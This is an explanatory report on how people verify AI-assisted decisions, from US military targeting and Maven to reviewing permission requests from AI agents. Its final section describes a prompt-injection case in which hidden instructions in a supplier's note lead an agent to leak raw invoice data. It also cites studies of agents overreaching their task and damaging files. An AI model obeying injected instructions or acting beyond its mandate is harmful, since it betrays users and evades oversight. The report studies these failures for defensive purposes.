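A missile launcher that leaves its shelter may be gone within the hour. For such targets, US forces use a faster process called dynamic targeting. They find the launcher, fix its position, track it, decide how to attack it, attack, and assess the result. Staff may know less about the target before they attack, but the same general standards of diligence apply, and they still have to validate the target and estimate collateral damage. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete almost the whole sequence by itself, with much less coordination and a much shorter approval process.

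The checking rule should therefore count delay against checking, along with staff time. If an hour's check gives the launcher time to fire at a city, the check could lead to more deaths than it prevents. Under the doctrine, commanders make as many decisions as possible in advance to reduce the delay. Only the commander of the joint force can put a target in the most urgent class, and must first assess and accept a higher risk. One of the doctrine's examples of such a target is a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction towards the force. Urgency is a much weaker reason to skip a check on a fuel depot that has stood in the same place for years.

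### Who must verify under the law

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on protecting civilians in war, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch it must first take every feasible step to check that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Just Security describes this part of it as binding custom. What is feasible depends on time, resources and circumstances, so planners with weeks to study a fixed site must do more than a pilot who has minutes.

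The treaty also says that if attackers doubt whether a normally civilian building, such as a school, is serving a military purpose, they must presume that it isn't. This presumption helps only if somebody has a doubt, and staff who see a school recorded as part of a naval base may have none.

Article 57 is less clear about people who only carry out an attack. It requires an attack to be stopped once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, but doesn't specify who must stop it. Under the British defence ministry's *Manual of the Law of Armed Conflict* (2004), anyone with discretion over how to carry out an attack has the duty to verify, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. People who merely carry out orders don't have that duty, but they must cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. When Britain ratified the treaty,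 it stated its understanding that the duty to cancel or suspend applies only to people with the authority and practical possibility to do so.

Under the British test, a pilot with orders to patrol an area and attack any launchers has to verify each one. Sailors who fire a missile at coordinates and a time chosen by planners have almost no discretion, so they may rely on those planners.

The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* reaches a similar result through a different rule. Subordinates don't have to screen their orders for questionable points of law, and may presume that an order is lawful unless they have specific knowledge to the contrary. They must still refuse an order that is clearly illegal or that they know to be illegal. A pilot who sees patients at the gate of a supposed depot can no longer presume that the order to attack it is lawful.

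Both rules make sense for a crew that has less information than the planners and no time to repeat their work. But the crew's reliance is justified only if somebody checked the target earlier. Just Security divides responsibility for verifying a target among the targeting officers, the lawyers and the commander. Cymek found in experiments that people who share a monitoring task tend to do less of it, and sharing the duty doesn't settle who will look up the latest image.

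Sharing the duty also makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. In the US view, an attack satisfies the law if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed that the target was lawful, even if that belief was wrong. Prosecutors could instead charge dereliction of duty, a military offence that doesn't require intent to hit civilians. They would have to show that a particular person had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it. The offence also covers only uniformed personnel, so a civilian analyst who left an old record unchanged couldn't be charged with it.

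### Three types of control in close air support

In close air support, aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops, and a mistake can kill the troops who asked for help. A controller with the troops directs the aircraft and clears them to attack. US forces use three types of control, which differ in what the controller must see.

| Type of control | What the controller must see | What one clearance covers |
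|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both the attacking aircraft and the target | One attack |
| 2 | Possibly neither, if someone else supplies the target information | One attack |
| 3 | Neither | Several attacks, within set limits |

Accounts of Type 2 vary. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, says the controller must see either the aircraft or the target, but joint doctrine lets a controller who can see neither use information from a scout or a drone.

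The type depends on risk, not on the weapon. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Aviation Employment Considerations*, a training handout, the commander issues guidance after a risk assessment and tries to leave the choice of type to the lowest-level commander the aircraft are supporting. Type 3 usually suits targets well away from friendly troops, such as a convoy that needs several attacks. Such a convoy may still be close to civilians, so low risk to friendly troops isn't enough reason to check the target less carefully.

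At the start, the controller tells the pilots which type of control applies, so they know whether the controller is watching the target or relying on someone else's report. The K&L Gates lawyers had no such information about the outline they received. A benefits office could do something similar by having each caseworker record whether they read the whole file, checked only the cited pages or relied on the summary.

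Clearance to attack also doesn't have to be the last check. *Joint Publication 3-09.3*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for close air support, discusses aborting an attack after launch. Aborting at that stage is useful only if someone is still watching and the weapon can still change course.

### Where Maven enters

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have software pick out objects in drone footage. Its successor, Palantir's Maven Smart System, is a decision support system that combines intelligence from many sources on a digital map. US forces use it in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and the Pentagon plans to give it stable long-term funding.

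Maven helps mainly with finding and locating targets, before anyone authorises a strike. The journalist Katrina Manson, cited by GZERO Media (2026), says that more than 179 data streams flow into the system. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and about 5,000 afterwards. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes an army demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did the work that took a team of 2,000 in 2003.

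If 20 people divided 5,000 targets among themselves over a ten-hour shift, they would have 2.4 minutes to review each one. Spending ten minutes on each target would take about 83 people. The staff and target numbers come from different settings, and processing a target doesn't mean attacking it. But the capacity formula from the benefits office applies here too, because software has increased the number of proposals faster than an army can train people to check them.

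In the war with Iran, US forces used AI to help strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to a sworn statement by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the statement was authentic. The strikes averaged about one target every three minutes. That pace alone doesn't prove that anyone skipped a check, because planners may have prepared many of the targets long before, and separate teams could work in parallel.

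Speed could also improve verification. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US operations in the Middle East, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts. Software could compare old database records with recent images and flag buildings that have changed. An analyst could then spend an hour on each of 50 doubtful sites instead of a minute on each of 3,000.

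Manson worries that the work behind a commander's decision now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it. Critics said much the same at a Washington hearing covered in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Global Security Review replies that analysts still verify the intelligence, lawyers still review it and commanders still decide. Both sides could be right, since an organisation can keep every step of a review and leave too little time for any of them. The Pentagon could help settle the dispute by publishing how long staff spend on each proposal and how often they reject one.

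The pressure on checkers is likely to grow. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, describes a tool built on AI agents and reports continuing concerns about how much power such software has and who governs it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It dates from 2012, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the latest update. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

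Under a Pentagon directive, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and must pass realistic tests. Senior officials have to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before troops use them, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make these reviews transparent and limit the waivers, and noted that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

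The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. Operators can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kinds of target to activate a weapon. A Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites the directive to support the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That phrase is misleading if it suggests that a person must approve every attack.

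The directive also does little to regulate Maven. If software proposes a target, a commander approves it and a pilot releases an ordinary bomb, the bomb has not selected anything. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating the whole sequence from detection to attack as a weapon system. The Pentagon would then have to test how often the staff and the software together chose the wrong building, as well as whether the bomb hit the building they chose. But a definition this broad could also subject routine intelligence software to reviews designed for weapons.

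On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December. A second Just Security article argues that the directive needs tighter definitions, but not an overhaul, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

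Other governments use similarly flexible language. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, quotes Britain's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase sets a minimum time for reviewing a target or a detection rate that reviewers must reach. The EU's AI Act, which sets rules for overseers, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

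### Relying on software as on a staff officer

Commanders have always relied on staff whose work they couldn't repeat. If a commander may accept an intelligence officer's judgment that a building is a depot, one can reasonably ask why a well-tested program should be different. A program can process more reports than any officer can read, and a tester can run it on thousands of known sites.

In comments to Task & Purpose, David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished AI that supports the process of identifying and striking targets from AI that controls it. The distinction helps in deciding who may order a strike, but is less useful for judging how much a commander relies on AI, because software that only supports a commander can still determine which 50 of 5,000 possible targets the commander considers.

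An officer can also do things that current software does unreliably. If a commander asks when the officer last looked at the building, a good officer will say "not since March" or admit to having copied the classification from the database. An officer who doubts a target can also object without being asked. One who lies about having checked can face a court martial. The Pentagon told NOTUS that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software, so the officer remains liable even if the program takes over some of the work.

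A good record at spotting tanks in open desert is also weak evidence that a program can tell a barracks from a clinic in a town. Armies may struggle to build a record for the harder task, because analysts can usually see after a strike whether the weapon hit the building but may never learn who was inside. If a system proposed 5,000 targets a day and misidentified 1% of them, 50 would be wrong, and staff who caught 70% of those errors would still let 15 through.

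Agreement between the program and the staff can be misleading too. If Maven and an analyst both rely on the same old database record, their agreement doesn't show that the record is still accurate.

How far commanders will have to rely on software depends partly on the unpublished doctrine. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an account of the Bloomberg report by the software company SoftwareSeni, says the new doctrine moves people from starting strikes to monitoring strikes that AI starts, with a veto they may have only seconds to use. In Baum and Laux's terms, the commander would become a switch instead of a gate, and a strike would go ahead unless someone objected. The account is second-hand and hard to reconcile with Admiral Brad Cooper's public assurance, quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

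Under either arrangement, a commander's belief that a target is lawful has to be reasonable. The belief is easier to defend if a person has compared the software's proposal with information from outside the database. US forces already identify two analysts on the picture that shows where a weapon will land. A commander could ask for the same two identifiers, and the date of the latest evidence, next to the statement of the building's current use.

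## Military cases in which reliance failed

Official inquiries have published findings on the mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the downing of allied aircraft by Patriot missiles in 2003. Most of the evidence on more recent cases in Gaza and Iran comes from anonymous officials who spoke to journalists.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. Planners had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 metres away. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the mistake to a congressional committee that July.

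The CIA had proposed the target, the only one it nominated in the campaign. Its officers knew the arms agency's street address, but none of their maps showed the building. They estimated its position from the numbering of buildings on parallel streets, using a land navigation method taught to soldiers. The method can bring a patrol to roughly the right place, but it isn't precise enough to target a building. The estimate then went forward as exact coordinates, so later readers could not tell how rough it was.

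Military reviewers were supposed to catch such mistakes. They compared the coordinates with a database entry for the target, but an analyst had based that entry on the CIA's proposal, so the two agreed. Tenet called this process circular. The reviewers' databases also listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, so a search for protected buildings near the target found nothing. The planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, according to The New York Times (2026).

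More reviewers would not have helped if they had searched the same databases. American diplomats had visited the new embassy, but nobody asked them. Before the strike, one intelligence officer told colleagues he suspected that the arms agency was in a different building, but nobody who heard this stopped the strike. Tenet told the committee that the agency had maintained its databases less well because it had spread its staff across too many tasks. In 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. China's government rejected the explanation that the strike was a mistake.

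### Patriot missiles in Iraq

Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its software classifies the objects on its radar and can fire at them, either with an operator's approval or automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. About ten days later, Patriot units shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's software classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The British defence ministry's inquiry found that the software's criteria for that type of missile were too broad. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They relied on the software's label and on an electronic signal that friendly aircraft send in reply to a query. The Tornado sent no reply, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's own communications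 equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little access to the wider airspace picture, which might have shown them a plane flying home.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the second shooting in his book *Army of None* (2018). A false missile track appeared on the radar, and a commander ordered a battery to ready its launchers, apparently expecting to decide separately whether to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

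The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review in 2005. Patriot had done its main job well, engaging all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it defended and probably stopping every one. The board blamed the shootdowns partly on poor identification of friendly aircraft and poor information sharing between units. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, in which operators "were trained to trust the system's software".

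That training suited a heavy missile attack, in which many people could die if an operator reacted slowly. In Iraq, however, there were nine missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. With some 60 Patriot units in the field, that made up to 2.5 million combinations of a flight and a unit. If the software had a one in a million chance of misclassifying a friendly plane in each combination, it would still be expected to make two or three such mistakes.

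The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training. More control alone would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down already had a say in whether to fire but had almost nothing to check the software's label against.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israeli forces in Gaza had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. Abraham's sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said the system rated how likely each person was to belong to an armed group and had at one point marked about 37,000 people.

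According to the report, staff first checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were linked to Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army gave officers general approval to use Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women.

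Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at half an hour each. An error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. If the sample contained 300 names, the true number could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2,500 to 5,000. The army could reasonably estimate that total from the sample, but could not use it to identify everyone who was wrongly marked.

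Confirming that a target was male could catch only one kind of error. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, or people who had acquired a militant's old phone. Men in these groups who were wrongly marked would have passed the check. The officers also said the number of targets depended on how high a rating the army required. A sample drawn at a strict threshold would not justify relying on names added after the army lowered it.

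The Israeli military denied the report's central claims. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently under its rules and international law. Even if this rule existed, some officers could have spent only 20 seconds on each name, so the denial does not settle what reviewers did. Records of which intelligence they opened before each approval would be much better evidence, but the military has not published any.

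### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a missile struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, but Bloomberg later put the number of children at 123. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible.

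The school's building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up separating the school from the base, the watchtowers near the school came down, and the school gained three public entrances. Satellite images also showed a sports field and brightly painted walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency's record still labelled the building a military target, and officers at Central Command, which ran the war, used that record to create the coordinates for the strike.

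Each record in the agency's database has a number and an organisation responsible for keeping it current. In The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a person familiar with the process could say only that responsibility for this record probably lay with either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's own intelligence staff. An airline, by contrast, has to know by name who may inspect an engine. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the agency, which focused more on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

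Specialists designate buildings as targets years in advance under several layers of oversight, a former senior defence official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. The record may then go unexamined until commanders consider a strike. That oversight may have worked well for the building as it was before 2013.

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed. According to a Los Angeles Times report described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the analyst recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the official record. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. The analyst may have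 assumed that anyone planning a strike would see the note. Under Pentagon rules, correcting the record required a request to someone with authority to change it, and it isn't publicly known whether the analyst made one.

Central Command's officers were responsible for checking what the agency sent them. When its data is old, intelligence officers are expected to update it with satellite images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the images used were seven years old. Their age alone can't explain the mistake, because pictures from about 2019 should already have shown the fence, the entrances and the play area. Either nobody studied them closely or nobody asked what they meant. Albergotti (2026) points out in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers who don't compare new pictures with older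 ones have little reason to doubt a military label.

Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would normally recheck such targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If anything seemed odd, they could request a software comparison of images from different dates. Nobody has established whether they did. It is also unclear whether Central Command requested vetting, the optional review of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. But three people familiar with the process told The Washington Post that older targets might not have received an updated check.

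The missile was a Tomahawk fired from a ship, so the crew could not see the school. Accounts differ on whether anyone could have intervened after the first hit. Just Security describes the principal moving pupils to a prayer room, which the second missile then struck. A father who was at the gate told The Washington Post that two more blasts followed within five or ten seconds. If he is right, no one could have reassessed the target between the blasts.

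### Warnings that commanders bypassed

In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had approved strikes despite warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources cited in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises CNN's earlier story, says the warnings were part of the Pentagon's software for developing targets. Analysts had been unable to update all the intelligence before the strikes began.

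US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, Air Force Times reports. Checking fresh images of each target for an hour would take 1,000 hours, or two ten-hour shifts for 50 analysts. The intelligence agencies have dozens and sometimes hundreds of analysts working with each regional command, according to The New York Times. These analysts had other work, and the full list of targets was longer than the first day's. Still, they could probably have done a short check of every target in the opening strikes if commanders had made it a priority.

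The reports don't establish how many records carried a warning. If almost all of them did, the warnings would have been little help in deciding which to check first. Commanders could still have checked sites close to homes and other civilian buildings first, or left doubtful ones for the second day, though they would have lost some of the element of surprise.

Fewer people were also working to prevent such mistakes. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to *Old intelligence and AI?*, Newswav's repost of a story from The Independent. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon had dissolved its wider civilian-protection mission as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put more emphasis on "lethality". Wes Bryant, who advised on targeting at the Pentagon until 2025, told The Intercept that a first set of images is only a starting point, but that relying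 on outdated images was common. His remark suggests that the practice began before the cuts. A larger team might have asked what else stood on the block, though there is no evidence that it would have reviewed this target.

### Human error and reliance on Maven

Maven suggested targets for the campaign, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Washington Post. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called a common human error in war. Albergotti's sources agreed, saying the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base at Minab had probably been on a list for years. Albergotti argues that software would have been less likely than people to miss the school, since even an internet search could have found it.

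Later reporting gave Maven a larger role. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had concluded that faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive use of Maven all contributed to the strike. The French site Developpez summarises that report in *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, but the headline overstates the finding by presenting the AI as the origin of the strike. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated data. Palantir declined to comment when The Washington Post asked about the strike in March. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself.

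The two explanations are fairly compatible. People created the record and failed to correct it, so the error did not begin with AI. If staff then took the absence of a flag in Maven as a sign that the record was current, they made the same kind of mistake as Skitka's students, who missed events that their aid did not flag. Just Security warned early on that such software could make an old classification look more analytically sound than it was.

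CNN's account is harder to reconcile with this one, in which the software gave no warning, because it describes commanders who bypassed warnings. Perhaps the warnings appeared in a different program, or senior officers saw them and the staff who prepared the target did not. Better flags would help staff who had none, but they would do little for a commander who had already decided to ignore them.

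The investigators' full report might resolve this. An officer from outside Central Command submitted findings in April, Cohen reports, and the command then held on to them. An unnamed US official told CNN that the delay came from a need to examine failures going back years. The command also restricted access to interviews with the people involved, though these could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes avoid repeating the mistake. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). By early December the Pentagon had apparently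 still not published it.

### Changes to Maven after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command also uses more public information about civilian activity and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

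Public information is useful because it doesn't come from the military's own database. Suppose 20 of 5,000 planned targets have become civilian buildings. If the software flags 90% of those, along with 5% of the rest, analysts have 267 cases to inspect. At an hour each, that would take 267 hours, compared with 5,000 for the full list. The software would miss two of the 20, and staff who treated unflagged targets as verified would let both through.

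These rates are invented, and the Pentagon has not published real ones for this task. Air Force Times cites older Pentagon data, from a 2024 Bloomberg report, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Those figures predate the changes, and recognising an object in an image is a different task from judging what a building is used for. The military could measure the new feature's accuracy by running it on several hundred former bases whose present use is already known.

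Maven still can't correct the official databases. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the school from one strike plan, the faulty record remains for the next planner, who may be using other software. Somebody has to be responsible for sending each correction to the database and confirming that the record has changed, or the flag could end up like the 2019 note.

### The report on a Chinese ship

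In September 2026, CNN reported that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report, which claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and the other two said that military aircraft were already in the air (Jerusalem Post, *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*).

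An analyst at a special operations command then discovered that AI had generated the report. A chatbot had wrongly identified the material on the ship. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

The discovery came after the report had set the operation in motion. Readers would normally assume that an analyst had identified the cargo from evidence. If the report had stated that a chatbot identified it, the first person to receive the report could have asked for the evidence before any aircraft took off. The lawyers at K&L Gates were in a similar position when they received the AI-assisted outline.

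CNN could not determine what the cargo actually was. The Jerusalem Post's account mentions only one analyst, who apparently both used the chatbot and discovered the problem. If so, the operation stopped because the analyst reconsidered their own work, not because an independent check caught the error. Unless a procedure required the analyst to look again, the Pentagon cannot count on anyone rechecking the next false report.

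### Common causes, with and without AI

| Case | Where the error entered | What later checkers relied on | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | An estimate of where an address was | Databases that repeated or shared the error | Diplomats who had visited the embassy |
| Patriot and the Tornado | The software's label | The label and a missing radio reply | A wider picture of the airspace |
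| Lavender, as +972 reported | The software's rating of a person | An average from a sample | The intelligence behind each name |
| Minab | A record from before the building became a school | That record, and reportedly Maven | The 2019 note or a public map |
| The Chinese ship | A chatbot's description of the cargo | The finished intelligence report | The evidence behind the report |

In each case, there was probably evidence that could have exposed the mistake, but the decision-makers did not see it. In Belgrade and Minab, someone on the American side had noticed that something was wrong. Another reviewer at the end would have done little unless that person had a reason to look for evidence elsewhere. It would have helped more to let the person who had doubts stop the strike, or at least add those doubts to the target's record.

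These cases became known only because reliance failed, so they can't show how often it fails. Commanders act on unchecked work every day, usually without a disaster. Some mistaken strikes never become public, especially where no journalist can reach the site.

Such failures can happen without AI, as when the arms agency was mislocated in 1999. Lawfare attributes mistaken US strikes in 2015 and 2021 more to the Pentagon's process for choosing targets than to its use of AI. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had been looking for a different building, but the coordinates they had for it led to an open field, so they chose a large building nearby that seemed to fit the description. They sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters that had the hospital on its no-strike list, but nobody there noticed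 the match.

In 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. Analysts had watched a driver for hours and concluded that he was carrying explosives. He worked for an aid organisation and had been loading containers of water. The Air Force's inspector general blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief. The analysts had live video, which the planners of the Minab strike lacked, but fresh evidence isn't enough if everyone watching it already believes the same thing.

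Software might do some of this work better than people, who get bored. A program that compares every target with a public map could have found the school in Minab. But there is little early evidence that AI makes strikes safer in general. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined the first use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm.

AI also increases the number of strikes that a force can plan. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, less than two weeks into the war. If one target in 1,000 is wrong, a force that strikes 50 targets a day hits a wrong one about every three weeks, while a force that strikes 1,000 a day hits about one a day.

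## Approving and reviewing the work of AI agents

An AI agent handling an unemployment appeal might request an employer's records, combine them with the claimant's file, recalculate the benefit, update the payment system and send a letter. A caseworker could check the letter, but the agent may have taken hundreds of smaller actions by then. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, a task with 300 actions has about a 26% chance of including at least one harmful action.

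A harmful action can look harmless when an agent asks for approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Partway through, instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the request to an earlier step and the original instruction.

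The reviewer also hasn't done the work and may know only what the agent displays, whereas a caseworker who writes a decision has had to read the file. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62.6% of the 115 software practitioners surveyed had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where agents are most widely used.

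| Arrangement | Who checks | What they rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The user, before every step | A short description of the next step |
| Approval of risky actions only | The user, for some steps | Whoever decided which steps are risky |
| Monitoring | The user, while the agent works | A running log, and noticing a problem in time |
| Review of finished work | The user or a colleague, afterwards | The result, tests and the agent's own report |
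| AI as first reader | A second model, with the user as backup | The second model's judgment |

### Approving each action

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably routine, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task, but they may do so out of preference rather than because they think a plan is dangerous.

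Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the people who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also used the result to promote a replacement for the requests. But the decline fits what experiments have found about rare errors and fading attention.

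People did much better in an independent study with more frequent errors. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. They blocked about 68% when the count excludes a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people were happy to allow.

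Those participants saw plain descriptions of each action, whereas programmers often see a raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether adding information to approval requests helps people reject unsafe actions. They asked 80 volunteers to decide whether to approve 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. People who saw only a conventional request approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions. The share fell to 43.3% when the request included the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also included the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, plus a sentence explaining what the action would do in light of those steps, and approved 24.2%. The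 difference between the third and fourth groups may be due to chance, as its 95% interval ran from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 4.

People who saw the fuller request, with its explanatory sentence, also refused more legitimate actions (14.2%, compared with 8.3% for the conventional request) and took longer to decide (a median of 33 seconds, compared with 16). Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are unsafe. At these rates, the fuller request would stop about three more unsafe actions, but it would also block about 58 more legitimate ones and take nearly five more hours. Under the checking rule, the fuller request is worthwhile only if an unsafe action does far more harm than a needless refusal.

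Few people are likely to spend 33 seconds on every request, since 300 requests would take almost three hours. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People may well overstate how careful they are. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read the requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss the prompts.

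### Approving only risky actions

Companies can reduce the number of approval requests by asking users only about actions that could do real harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system, in which the agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files inside the user's project, because version control, which stores earlier copies, lets the user undo a bad edit. Most other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, need a further check.

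Another method is to run the agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and services it can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cuts approval requests by 84%. The user then relies on whoever set up the sandbox to have chosen the right limits.

Users who set their own limits on what an agent can do without approval often make them too loose. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a request for approval. Many of these rules, for example, allowed any Python code, which is almost the same as allowing everything. Among 290 reports of agents damaging files, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 80 in which the user had turned on automatic approval and 31 in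 which a request for approval gave the user too little information. The reports don't show how often either practice leads to damage.

Yan also tested rules written in advance. Before the simulated day began, some participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. When the requests came, they approved 66.8% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40.3% among people who reviewed every action.

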